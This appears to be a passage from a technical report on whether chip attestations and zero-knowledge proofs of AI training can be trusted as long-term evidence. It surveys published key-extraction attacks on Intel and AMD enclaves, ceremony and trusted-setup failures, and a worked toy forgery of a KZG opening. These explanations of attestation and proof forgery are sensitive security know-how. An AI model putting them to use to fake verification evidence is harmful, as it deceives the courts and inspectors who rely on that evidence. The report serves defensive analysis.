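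When a flaw affects a whole line of chips, chipmakers release a fix and later stop treating unpatched machines as trustworthy. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a study of Intel's enclaves also known as SGX.Fail, shows how slow this can be. In December 2021, researchers privately told Intel about ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that could expose an enclave's signing keys. They published it in August 2022, and the attack code was public. Intel originally planned to stop trusting unpatched machines in March 2023, then moved the date up to the end of November 2022, or January 2023 for some popular servers and desktops. So for more than three months after publication, a verifier who followed Intel's guidance could accept a quote from a machine whose keys might have been stolen using the public code. The break date was even earlier, because the researchers had the attack by December 2021.

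### When a chipmaker closes its verification service

In Intel's older attestation system, the machine encrypted the signature in its quote so that only Intel could check it. Intel's server then returned a signed report on whether the quote was valid. Intel shut the service down in April 2025, so outsiders can't verify a quote that someone saved but never submitted.

Those who kept Intel's reports are better off, because each report includes the time Intel made it. If the machine's attestation key leaked in 2023, a report from 2021 would still show that the quote existed before the leak, provided Intel's report-signing key stayed secret.

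Verifiers who use the newer system, and check quotes themselves, no longer get a dated statement from Intel unless they arrange for something similar.

### What researchers have extracted

Researchers have repeatedly obtained enclave signing keys, and in 2026 two teams forged attestations without one. The table shows what each team got and what access it needed.

| Year | Attack | What the researchers obtained | Access and equipment |
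|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | Attestation keys from Intel machines | Control of the machine's software |
| 2019 | Buhren and colleagues | The fixed signing key of early AMD server chips | Control of the host and its firmware |
| 2020 | SGAxe | Attestation keys from an Intel machine that Intel still trusted | Control of the machine's software |
| 2021 | Buhren and colleagues | Signing keys or seeds from three generations of AMD chips | Physical access, with the case open |
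| 2022 | PowerDVD case in SGX.Fail | Attestation keys from an outdated Intel machine | An old computer and the Foreshadow attack |
| 2025 | WireTap | A signing key from an Intel server | Physical access for under 45 minutes, under $1,000 |
| 2025 | TEE.fail | The certifying key of a fully trusted Intel server | Physical access for about 15 minutes, under $1,000 |
| 2026 | Shen and Qin | The root seed of an AMD server chip | Control of the host's software and firmware |
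| 2026 | Mior | No key, but forged AMD reports | Control of the host's software |
| 2026 | DDRop | No key, but forged Intel measurements | One brief visit, then software; $159 in parts |

CyberLink, which makes the disc player PowerDVD, sends the secrets that unlock high-definition discs only to computers that prove they are running a genuine enclave. The researchers extracted the attestation keys from an old Intel laptop chip and ran CyberLink's enclave code outside any enclave. CyberLink's server could not distinguish this setup from a genuine enclave and sent the secrets. CyberLink could have refused all machines with outdated firmware, but that would have shut out customers who hadn't installed updates.

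A court in 2037 has fewer options than CyberLink had. An honest quote from 2026 comes from a machine and firmware of that year, which the chipmaker will probably regard as outdated by 2037. If the court requires an up-to-date machine, it has to reject all old quotes, but if it accepts outdated machines, it also admits quotes from machines with known flaws. The court can judge the machine by 2026 standards only if it has outside evidence of when the quote existed.

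The break date is harder to determine for the AMD attack by Shen and Qin. The attack works on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with the company's current enclave system, and the seed it extracts can be used to sign reports for any firmware version. One of the flaws it exploits is in startup code that AMD can't change after manufacture. AMD mentioned that flaw in a 2021 security bulletin without giving technical details. Shen and Qin showed how to exploit it in January 2026 and reported extracting the seed in April. AMD answered that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a vulnerability it had already disclosed.

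A court would put the disclosure date of the complete attack at 2026. The break date could be any time since Milan chips were released in 2021, because a capable attacker might have found the same attack before it was disclosed. A training attestation made on a Milan chip in early 2026 may therefore have been forgeable on the day the developer made it, so a timestamp from that day would not rule out forgery.

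The physical attacks have become much cheaper. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment that can observe traffic between a processor and its memory, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. With the certifying key of an Intel server, they could sign quotes for enclaves that did not exist. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one such quote passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust even though its measurements were nonsensical. On AMD machines, the same method gave them signing keys belonging to software inside an enclave, which is a smaller loss than AMD's attestation key would have been.

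They also defeated attestation for AI workloads. They passed off a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA graphics chip in another computer as coming from their own computer, and ran the workload without any protection. This matters for training because the system that Chantasantitam and colleagues built relies on both Intel and NVIDIA chips. If a forger controls the Intel attestation, the NVIDIA attestation may show only that a genuine graphics chip exists somewhere.

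Revocation is a response to a leaked key, but attackers can also forge attestations without one. In *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), the attacker installs a small device between the processor and its memory. The attacker can then start a virtual machine with any software and replace its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The Intel chip signs the false measurement with its own key. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describes how an attacker who controls an AMD host can also obtain valid but false reports, using only software.

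Registering machines doesn't prevent forgeries of this kind, because the quote does come from the registered machine. To stop them, the chipmaker would have to learn that somebody had tampered with the machine and then revoke its certificate, even though its key is still secret. Backdating a quote takes some preparation, because the quote shows which firmware the machine is running. But a developer that had kept a machine on its 2026 firmware could produce a quote in 2031 that looked five years old.

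### The bot that issued fake attestations

TEE.fail publicly demonstrated a bot that created fake attestations and signed them with a genuine key stolen from an Intel machine. Anyone who received one of these attestations would have seen a valid signature and certificates leading back to Intel.

The attack was published on 28 October 2025. Intel responded to a bot that issued fake quotes by updating its revocation lists, and asked everyone who verifies its quotes to make sure their copy dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. With the new list, a quote from the bot should fail verification. But the bot came with a sample verification tool that stored a copy of the older list, and Intel warned that the tool would keep accepting the fake quotes because nobody had updated that copy.

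Revocation leaves the quote unchanged. Its signature and those on its certificates are still mathematically correct. The only sign of revocation is a serial number on a list that the verifier must fetch separately. An older list, issued before the revocation, also has a valid signature from Intel. A program can avoid relying on an expired list only if it compares the list's expiry date with a reliable clock and refuses to continue when that date has passed.

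A court checking whether a quote was valid in October 2025 would deliberately use a list from that month. A fake quote from the bot, dated October 2025, would pass this check. The archived list is authentic and the court has followed the correct procedure, but the result doesn't show when the quote was made.

Intel was able to act within two weeks because the demonstration was public and the bot's quotes identified which machine's certificate to revoke. If a developer secretly extracted a key, signed one false quote and stored it for a future lawsuit, Intel would have nothing to investigate. The Hacker News reported when the attack came out that there was no evidence anyone had used it outside research. That makes mass abuse seem less likely, but a single forgery kept secret might leave no evidence until the trial.

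### Physical attacks and the chipmakers' threat model

Intel and AMD both consider these physical attacks out of scope rather than failures of their products. Intel repeats this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD states it in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), which adds that the company does not plan to provide mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't repair the memory encryption of current processors with an update. Machines in use today will therefore remain vulnerable for as long as they run.

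This position is reasonable for a customer such as a bank that rents an enclave from a large cloud company. The cloud company locks its buildings, employs guards, and has little reason to attack its customers' machines. The engineer points out that a hardware attack in the company's data center would involve several people, any of whom could leave traces or talk.

None of this protects an outsider from a developer that attests to its own training on its own machines, because the developer already has the physical access these attacks need. An attack takes only 15 minutes, and $1,000 is negligible beside the cost of training a large model. If a register required keys from 1,000 machines, the attacks would take 250 hours, or a little over ten days of continuous work with one set of equipment. Installation would take longer, and more people would know about the fraud, but money would not be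 much of an obstacle.

The developer could rent its machines from an independent data center instead. The outsider would then depend on the data center's guards and records. This is much better if the two companies have no shared interest in cheating. Over a 29-year evidence term, though, the data center must also prevent anyone from taking a key when it sells or scraps the machines. A chip that signed an attestation in 2026 could be on the second-hand market by 2032 with its secrets still in it.

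Under an international agreement, the attacker could be a government. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access among the ways an attacker could reach a server, along with insiders and tampering during delivery. A state under inspection could order a data center on its territory to cooperate, and it might also approach the chipmaker. The engineer argues in the post that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep secret material from which they could derive the keys of individual machines, and that their government could demand it, but calls this speculative. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD does keep the seeds for the alternative keys that it gives to cloud companies. Inspectors from one country may therefore hesitate to rely on chips from another, even if no researcher has broken them.

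### Signing keys that change over time

Cryptographers have designed signatures that would prevent much of the backdating described above. In a forward-secure signature scheme, the public key stays the same while the secret key changes at regular intervals. At the end of each period, the chip computes the next key with a one-way function U and erases the current one:

kᵢ₊₁ = U(kᵢ)

Every signature includes its period, which the verifier uses with the public key to check the signature. A thief who steals the key in one period can compute all the later keys, but not the earlier ones. AMD's chain of seeds gives the opposite protection, since a newer seed yields the older ones.

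Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner formally defined forward-secure signatures in 1999 and gave a scheme whose keys do not grow in proportion to the number of time periods. A cruder version needs only ordinary signatures. The chip generates a separate key pair for each month, the chipmaker certifies each public key for its month, and the chip erases each secret key when its month ends. Thirty years would take 360 key pairs, which is very little data.

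With a forward-secure key and yearly periods, the court in 2037 would have to ask only whether anyone had the key by the end of 2026, instead of whether anyone obtained it at any time up to 2037. If the yearly risk of a leak is 3%, the invented figure used earlier, the chance that the evidence survives rises from 0.97¹¹ = 0.72 with an ordinary key to 0.97. The scheme would also limit attacks such as DDRop, because a chip tricked into signing a false measurement in 2031 would sign it with the key for 2031.

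Key-insulated signatures, which Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, go further. A master key stays on a separate, better-protected device, which the signing machine needs to obtain the key for each new period. Someone who steals the keys for a few periods can't forge signatures for any other period, earlier or later. In the stronger version, the device can't sign by itself. An inspectorate could keep the device, so a developer couldn't get the master key by taking its own servers apart.

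Both designs work only if old keys are destroyed. Current chips derive their keys from a permanent secret in the silicon, so a chip can still recalculate, and therefore leak, its 2026 key in 2031. A forward-secure chip would have to physically destroy the old secret or keep the changing key in protected memory that can be reliably erased.

The chip also has to detect when a period ends. If it takes the time from its host computer, the developer can stop the clock. The developer could also switch off a few machines in December 2026, store them, and extract their keys in 2031. Those keys would still be valid for 2026. Inspectors could reduce this risk by requiring every registered machine to sign a message early in each new period, and by treating any machine that fails to do so as suspect from its last successful check.

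Changing the keys doesn't stop a developer that is dishonest from the start. Under a forward-secure scheme, a developer that extracts a key in 2026 can sign false quotes for 2026 and every later period. Key insulation would limit it to the periods whose keys it had taken. In either case, the developer has to plan the fraud before it knows which lawsuit or inspection it will face, whereas an ordinary key lets it wait until it knows. A leak of the chipmaker's root key would still be serious, because whoever had it could certify a new public key and claim that the key had been in use since 2026. The court could detect this only if someone had registered the original public key.

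Intel's and AMD's chips today use neither kind of signature in their quotes. A developer can't add one afterward to an attestation that a chip signed in 2026, so they would have to rely on a trusted timestamp from before the leak.

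## What can a compromised trusted setup do to a proof of training?

A proof of training involves no signing key, but some proof systems need a trusted setup. Anyone who still has the trapdoor, the secret randomness used in that setup, can forge a proof that a model came from data or code the developer never used. Groth16 has a trapdoor, as do systems built on KZG polynomial commitments, which Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2010.

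### Why the setup needs a secret

In KZG, every verifier checks polynomials at the same random point, τ, which the setup fixes in advance and hides from provers. The setup publishes 1, τ, τ², τ³ and so on in scrambled form, as points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add scrambled numbers or multiply them by ordinary ones, but unscrambling them probably requires a large quantum computer or new mathematics. A developer can therefore calculate the scrambled value of its polynomial at τ without knowing τ. This value is the commitment, and it is short however long the polynomial is.

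The trapdoor also has a legitimate use in defining zero-knowledge proofs. A proof is zero-knowledge if a program called a simulator, using the trapdoor instead of the private data, could have produced an equally convincing one. Since the simulator never had the data, a proof that looks just like its output can't reveal any of it.

In a lecture, Groth (2017) shows why the simulator can't be available to everyone. If it were, anybody could find out whether a statement was true by running the simulator on it and checking the resulting proof. The proof would pass if the statement was true, because simulated proofs look like real ones, and fail if it was false, because the system is sound. Nobody would then need the developer's data or a proof from the developer. For statements that are hard to settle, the simulator must therefore have an advantage over ordinary provers, and in these systems that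 advantage is the trapdoor. A developer that has the trapdoor can run the simulator on a false statement and get a proof that passes.

A compromised setup need not expose the training data. Fuchsbauer proved, under a plausible hardness assumption, that Groth's scheme stays zero-knowledge even if somebody chose the parameters maliciously. The compromise harms the people who rely on the proof, so they have more reason to worry about the setup than the developer who chooses the proof system.

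### A forged opening

A small example shows how the forgery works. It leaves out the elliptic curve and uses remainders after division by 101, where a real system uses a number about 77 digits long. Let the secret τ be 5, and let the polynomial

p(x) = x² + 3

encode a training set, so that p(1) stands for the first record, p(2) for the second, and so on. The commitment is p(5) = 28.

An auditor asks for record 2, which is p(2) = 7. To prove this, the developer uses the fact that p(x) − 7 is divisible by x − 2:

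(x² − 4) / (x − 2) = x + 2

The proof value is x + 2 at the secret point, which also happens to be 7. The auditor checks that

28 − 7 = 7 × (5 − 2)

In the real system she can check this on the scrambled numbers without learning τ.

Now suppose the developer wants to show 9 instead of 7. Dividing p(x) − 9 by x − 2 leaves a remainder, so no polynomial gives the proof value, and a developer that has only the scrambled powers is stuck. One that knows τ = 5 doesn't need a polynomial. It just solves

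28 − 9 = w × 3 (mod 101)

The answer is w = 40, because 40 × 3 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 101. The auditor's check passes, and the same method works for any other value.

Suppose 7 stands for a stolen medical record and 9 for a licensed one. Because the commitment would no longer bind the developer to any particular record, the developer could train on the stolen record, publish the commitment in 2026, and show a court the licensed record in 2034.

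A forger needs only the commitment and the trapdoor, not the data, so an opponent in a lawsuit could also falsely open an honest developer's commitment to show a stolen record. If the developer then opened the same position truthfully, the court would have two valid but contradictory openings. It could conclude that somebody had broken the system but could not tell which opening was false.

With the trapdoor, a developer can also forge an entire proof of training. The developer could falsely claim that a model was trained on a particular dataset, or that its training run stayed below a treaty's compute limit.

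### Why a forgery leaves no trace

Without the elliptic curve, the check in Groth16 is a single equation:

A·B = α·β + v·γ + C·δ

The proof consists of A, B and C. The setup fixes α, β, γ and δ, and the verifier calculates v from the public statement, which here includes the commitments to the data and the weights. An honest prover masks A and B with fresh random numbers, which leaves only one value of C that balances the equation. A forger who knows the setup's secrets picks A and B at random and solves for C. Both methods produce a random A and B with a matching C, so no one can tell their proofs apart, even with unlimited computing power.

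PLONK, a widely used system built on KZG, offers nearly the same protection. In *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK*, Sefranek found and fixed a gap in its original specification and proved that simulated proofs in the corrected version are statistically almost identical to real ones. Developers want this property because it hides their data, but it also prevents investigators from learning anything from a suspicious proof.

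An enclave leak is easier to investigate and respond to than a compromised setup, because a quote usually identifies the machine that signed it and the chipmaker can revoke that machine's certificate. A proof doesn't identify the machine that produced it. If people come to distrust a setup, they can only stop using its parameters, and every earlier proof made with those parameters remains in doubt.

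### Ceremonies with many participants

Developers avoid depending on one person's honesty by creating the secret in a ceremony. *Lite-PoT* (2025) describes the usual method, called powers of tau, in which participants take turns to multiply the hidden secret by a random number of their own. In the toy system, a ceremony with three participants might go like this:

| Participant | Secret factor | New value for τ | New value for τ² |
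|---|---|---|---|
| University | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Regulator | 7 | 35 | 13 |
| Rival developer | 3 | 4 | 16 |

The regulator multiplies the value for τ by 7 and the value for τ² by 49, and the rival developer multiplies them by 3 and 9. The final secret is 5 × 7 × 3 = 105, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 101. In a real ceremony all these values are scrambled, so nobody sees the result. One honest participant is enough to keep the secret hidden. If the regulator destroys her 7, for example, the other two know only that the secret is 15 times an unknown nonzero number.

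*Why and How zk-SNARK Works* (2019) points out that nobody can currently prove they have deleted a number, and it recommends choosing unrelated participants for the ceremony, ideally competitors. This suits an international agreement, because each government can contribute and then has to trust only itself. A court reviewing the proof in 2037 would not have taken part, so it would have to trust that at least one participant was honest and careful.

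More participants make it easier to believe that at least one neither kept nor leaked their number. If each of 20 people independently had a 50% chance of keeping or leaking theirs, all 20 would do so about once in a million ceremonies. Real participants are not independent, however. They may all run the same software with the same faulty random-number generator, and one organization may enter under 20 names.

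Somebody also has to check the final parameters, because a dishonest coordinator could discard all the contributions and publish parameters made from its own secret. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) describes simple attacks that are possible unless every user, or every participant, does this check. The method's designers had expected the coordinator and interested outsiders to do it, since checking a single update for a circuit with about two million multiplications could take 55 minutes. Baghery gives a much faster check. A developer that wants a court to be able to repeat the check later should archive the ceremony's full record with the proof.

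### One setup for each circuit, or one for all

Groth16 needs two ceremonies. The first produces parameters that many circuits can share, where a circuit is the set of equations that describes one computation. The second creates the keys for one circuit. Each ceremony needs at least one honest participant, because the full secret from either is enough to forge proofs. The first ceremony's secret is more dangerous because it compromises every circuit that uses those parameters, instead of just one.

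For training, the second ceremony is more likely to be the weak point. A new model architecture or a new rule for adjusting the weights changes the equations, so the developer has to repeat this ceremony. Outsiders who joined a well-known public ceremony may not take part each time one company changes its circuit. If only the developer's employees take part, the developer may hold the trapdoor for its own proof.

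PLONK (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019) avoids this repetition by using one universal setup for any circuit up to a chosen size. Anyone can update the parameters later, so an inspector who distrusts the original ceremony can multiply in her own secret and require the developer to use the result. Her update protects only later proofs that use the new parameters. Because many developers can share a universal setup, one compromised ceremony undermines the evidence of all who used it.

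A regulator could run a setup alone if nobody else had to believe the proof. *Spam Prevention Using zk-SNARKs for Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Content Sharing Systems* (2021) uses this arrangement for a service that both creates the keys and checks the proofs. If the service kept the trapdoor, it could forge proofs, but it would be the only one deceived by them. A court or foreign inspector who checked a training proof later would have to trust the regulator, which may no longer exist by then.

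### A trapdoor kept from the start and one recovered later

A trapdoor that somebody kept from the start puts every proof under those parameters in doubt, and a timestamp can't help.

If the participants destroyed their numbers and somebody reconstructs the trapdoor in 2031, perhaps with a quantum computer, only proofs that might have been made in 2031 or later are in doubt, so a proof with a trusted timestamp from 2026 is still safe.

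The break date can also come years after a careless mistake. Suppose each of the six participants in a small 2024 ceremony forgot to wipe a disk, but none of them shared theirs. Nobody could forge a proof until someone collected all six disks. If a government seized the last one in 2031, the break date would be 2031.

A later reader usually can't tell these cases apart. *ZKPs* (2020) notes that users never learn whether somebody compromised a setup, at the time or afterward. A court can still ask who might have had the trapdoor. The possibility that the six participants jointly kept the secret in 2024 is a weak reason to doubt the developer's proof if they were competitors who had no dealings with the developer, and a much stronger one if they were its contractors.

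### Setups that failed

The best-documented failure, in the cryptocurrency Zcash, didn't require anyone to have kept the setup's secret. Zcash launched in October 2016 and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that hidden payments are valid, so anyone who can forge a proof can create coins from nothing. Its first proof system was a faster variant of an older one called Pinocchio. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of flaws in such systems, the variant's designers referred to Pinocchio's security proof instead of giving their own.

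The new setup produced extra values that neither the verifier nor an honest prover needed. *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) showed that a dishonest prover could use them to turn a valid proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of any other. In a training system with this flaw, a developer could have made a genuine proof for a small licensed dataset and converted it into a valid-looking proof for a dataset it never used.

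Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018 while preparing a talk. Four people kept it secret and quietly included a fix in a scheduled upgrade on 28 October (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency*). They warned two other cryptocurrencies in November and told the public on 5 February 2019, when some smaller projects still had the flaw. The company saw no sign of counterfeiting but conceded it couldn't be certain.

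The disclosure date was therefore more than two years after the break date. During the last 11 months of that period, insiders knew that old proofs were unreliable while everyone else still trusted them.

Publishing a ceremony's record is normally good practice, but this record contained the dangerous values. Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) quotes Zcash Foundation board member Andrew Miller as saying the risk would have been much higher if the record had been distributed more widely.

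In February 2026, people exploited two live systems whose operators had left the setup unfinished. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces both cases to one skipped command. The common software tool for Groth16 starts with γ and δ equal, as placeholders, and the second ceremony is supposed to multiply δ by a random number. Nobody had run it. With γ = δ, an attacker can copy A = α and B = β from the public verification key and set C = −v. The equation then reads

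α·β = α·β + v·γ − v·γ

which is true for any statement. The attacker doesn't need to know any secret.

Around 20 February an attacker used this to make 29 withdrawals from Veil, a small payment-privacy service, without having deposited anything. The attacker took 2.9 ether in total and later returned it. Veil had paid for a security audit, but according to Rekt's *Default Settings*, the audit did not cover the faulty verifier. Days later, friendly hackers emptied Foom, a lottery with the same flaw, before a thief could. zkSecurity values what they removed at about $1.5 million.

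A court could detect this failure in 2037, because the values for γ and δ in the archived verification key would be identical. It would then have to disregard every proof under that key, since anyone could have forged one from the first day. But this check doesn't catch a ceremony whose only participant was dishonest. That person's random number makes γ and δ different, and anyone who knows the number can still forge a proof by setting C = −v·γ/δ.

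Even when the setup is sound, the program that checks proofs can have a bug. Provers often split a long computation into pieces and make one final proof that all the pieces passed. A Code4rena audit (2025) found a bug, rated medium risk, in a system called SP1, whose functions for checking final proofs didn't compare the root of the keys used for the pieces with the trusted root. Because such bugs are possible, a 2026 record that a proof was accepted is weak evidence without the proof itself, which a later reader can check again with corrected software.

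### Large ceremonies or no secret at all

A large public ceremony can make it very unlikely that anyone keeps the trapdoor. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) reports that more than 90 people contributed to a later Zcash ceremony over six weeks, and proposes recruiting publishers, universities and civil-society auditors for a ceremony of its own. Once one contributor has deleted their secret number, nobody has to guard anything, but an enclave's signing key has to stay secret for as long as the evidence must be trusted. The resulting proofs are also small and quick to check.

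Other proof systems use only public randomness or hash functions, so there is no secret to keep. They can still be zero-knowledge. In theory, their simulator works by controlling the hash function's answers, which nobody can do in practice. A court doesn't have to judge whether the participants in a decades-old setup were honest, and a forger can't have had a trapdoor since before the proof was made. The proofs are larger, often by a factor of hundreds or more. That is a serious problem on a blockchain, where thousands of computers store every proof, but a regulator who receives one final proof per model would hardly notice it. Small size is therefore a weak reason to accept a secret setup for evidence that has to last.

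A proof system without a trusted setup can still have other flaws. In May 2022 Zcash introduced Orchard, its first payment pool without a trusted setup. On 29 May 2026 Taylor Hornby, a security engineer working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, found that Orchard's equations left out a necessary condition. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby's test program created unlimited fake coins on a private copy of the network. Developers repaired the flaw within days, but it had existed for four years, and cryptography alone can't show whether anyone exploited it.

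Zcash had a separate check, because its software counts the coins that enter and leave each pool. According to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs proposes new Zcash upgrade to prove ZEC supply*, the Zcash Foundation said these counts showed that the total supply was intact. A proof of training has no comparable check, so its equations have to be right from the start. Zcash (2026) has since built a replacement pool, Ironwood, around a formally verified version of the Orchard circuit, which means there is a mathematical proof that the equations enforce the intended rules. Developers of training proofs could formally verify their own circuits too, with or without a trusted setup.

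## How exposed are today's signatures and proofs to quantum computers and new mathematics?

A forger doesn't need to steal a signing key if she can calculate it from the public key, or to keep a setup's trapdoor if she can calculate it from the public parameters. RSA signatures are safe only while nobody can factor very large numbers. Elliptic-curve signatures and KZG depend on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to work out how many times a point on a curve was added to itself, given the point and the result. A large quantum computer could solve both problems. In December 2026 it also became likely that new mathematics had weakened some elliptic curves, with no quantum computer involved.

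### What Shor's algorithm does

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could solve both problems by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 91, for example, take the powers of 3 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 91:

3, 9, 27, 81, 61, 1, 3, 9, …

The pattern repeats every six steps, so 3⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 91. It equals (3³ − 1) × (3³ + 1), or 26 × 28. The first number shares the factor 13 with 91 and the second shares the factor 7, so 91 = 7 × 13. If the pattern for 3 had not revealed the factors, another starting number probably would have.

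An ordinary computer can do this for 91, but a 2,048-bit RSA key has 617 digits and its pattern is far too long to write out. A quantum computer can hold a combination of an enormous number of exponents and calculate the remainders for the whole combination. Shor's algorithm then applies a Fourier transform before reading out the result, because reading it out directly would give only one random remainder. The transform makes most outcomes cancel and leaves mainly those that reveal the length of the pattern.

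For an elliptic-curve key, let G be the public starting point, k the secret key and Q = kG the public key. The pattern is in the function

f(x, y) = xG + yQ

If x rises by k and y falls by 1, the value stays the same, because kG and Q are the same point. Finding this pattern reveals k. The same calculation on a KZG setup's published value τG reveals the trapdoor τ.

Longer keys add very little protection against quantum computers. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Post-Quantum Encryption*, the time a quantum computer needs to break RSA grows only slightly faster than the square of the key's length, so doubling the length would make the attack take between four and five times as long.

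### Hash functions lose much less

Quantum computers have a weaker method for attacking hash functions. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps. Finding a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint as a given file would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts on an ordinary computer and about 2¹²⁸ steps with Grover's algorithm. At a billion steps per second, 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 10²² years. Dividing the search among 10,000 quantum computers would make it only 100 times faster.

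A developer that plans its fraud in advance has an easier task because it can choose both files. Finding a matching pair takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer, and the faster quantum methods need an impractically large quantum memory. Slides by Stern (2026) show that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept SHA-384 and SHA-512, two longer relatives of SHA-256, in its quantum-resistant suite.

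The dataset fingerprint that Chantasantitam and colleagues use is a partial exception, because it is a product of hashes. The usual argument that nobody can find two datasets with the same product assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, and Shor's algorithm would make them easy. A forger would still have to find records whose logarithms add up to the right total, so the fingerprint might hold for some time, but its security would no longer be proven. A developer can easily avoid this problem by also attesting to an ordinary hash of the complete list of records.

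### How large a quantum computer would have to be

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit. Physical qubits are error-prone, so a useful machine must combine hundreds or more of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. By May 2025 Gidney had lowered the qubit estimate to less than a million, with a running time of under a week.

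Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography takes a smaller quantum computer. An analysis from the EUROCRYPT 2026 conference, cited by The CyberSec Guru, puts the requirement for P-256, the most common curve on the web, at about 1,193 logical qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a similar 256-bit curve within minutes. The estimates are still falling. In September, researchers halved a quantum resource benchmark for one of the main operations in such an attack, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026).

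Existing machines are much smaller. IBM's Condor chip of 2023 has 1,121 physical qubits, and Google's Willow chip of 2024, which makes fewer errors, has 105. In June 2026 an advisory board to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that no quantum computer could yet break the cryptography in blockchains, which use the same kinds of curve.

Forecasts of when a quantum computer could break elliptic-curve signatures are uncertain, but they fall well within the longer periods for which evidence must stay trustworthy. In a 2025 paper summarized by the security company Project Eleven, Dallaire-Demers and colleagues expect a machine capable of breaking a 256-bit curve between about 2027 and 2033, on optimistic assumptions about hardware. Even if that forecast is several years too early, an elliptic-curve signature from 2026 could become forgeable before the European court in the earlier example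 reads it in 2040.

The US government has set deadlines for replacing this cryptography in its own systems. The White House memo *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns federal agencies that a capable quantum computer would defeat both encryption and the methods computers use to authenticate each other.

| Deadline | What has to change |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
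| 2030 | High-value and high-impact federal systems change how they agree on encryption keys |
| 2031 | The same systems change their digital signatures |
| 2035 | Federal agencies finish the whole migration |

The first date comes from NSA policy (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The other three come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *Post-quantum deadlines scatter from 2027 to 2035* (Robinson, 2026) traces the 2035 date to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has said it will soon publish a faster timetable.

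These deadlines don't bind a private AI developer, and they put signatures after encryption. A developer that followed them anyway could still be making vulnerable attestations in 2031. If that evidence had to last 14 or 29 years, as in the two radiation cases, the last of those attestations would have to convince a court in 2045 or 2060. Changing the algorithm in 2031 also wouldn't protect the attestations already in the archive.

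### The disclosures of late 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography that one of its internal AI models had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding certain points close together. NIST's two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra structure that keeps the keys small. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This is much faster than exponential time, though slower than Shor's algorithm on RSA.

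Before publishing the work, Anthropic showed it to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve, but still advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

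That qualification matters more for evidence than for most uses of a signature. A website can replace ML-DSA when a better attack appears. But if a developer signs evidence with ML-DSA in 2027 for a case that may be decided in 2055, structured-lattice problems must stay hard to solve for 28 years, or the developer has to renew the evidence in the meantime.

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity authorities said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems already in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration. Its guidance listed algorithms to look for: elliptic-curve signatures and key exchange on any curve other than P-384 or P-521, the EdDSA family of signatures, some older methods, and pairing-based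 cryptography.

A verifier needs pairings to multiply scrambled numbers in the final check of Groth16 or KZG. Pairings let her check an equation such as A·B = α·β + v·γ + C·δ without knowing the secrets. Many of the shortest proofs therefore depend on a kind of cryptography that the NSA wants its operators to find and replace.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that the warning was unrelated to the lattice results, although some early coverage, including Otto's, had connected the two (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods. They said they would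 move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

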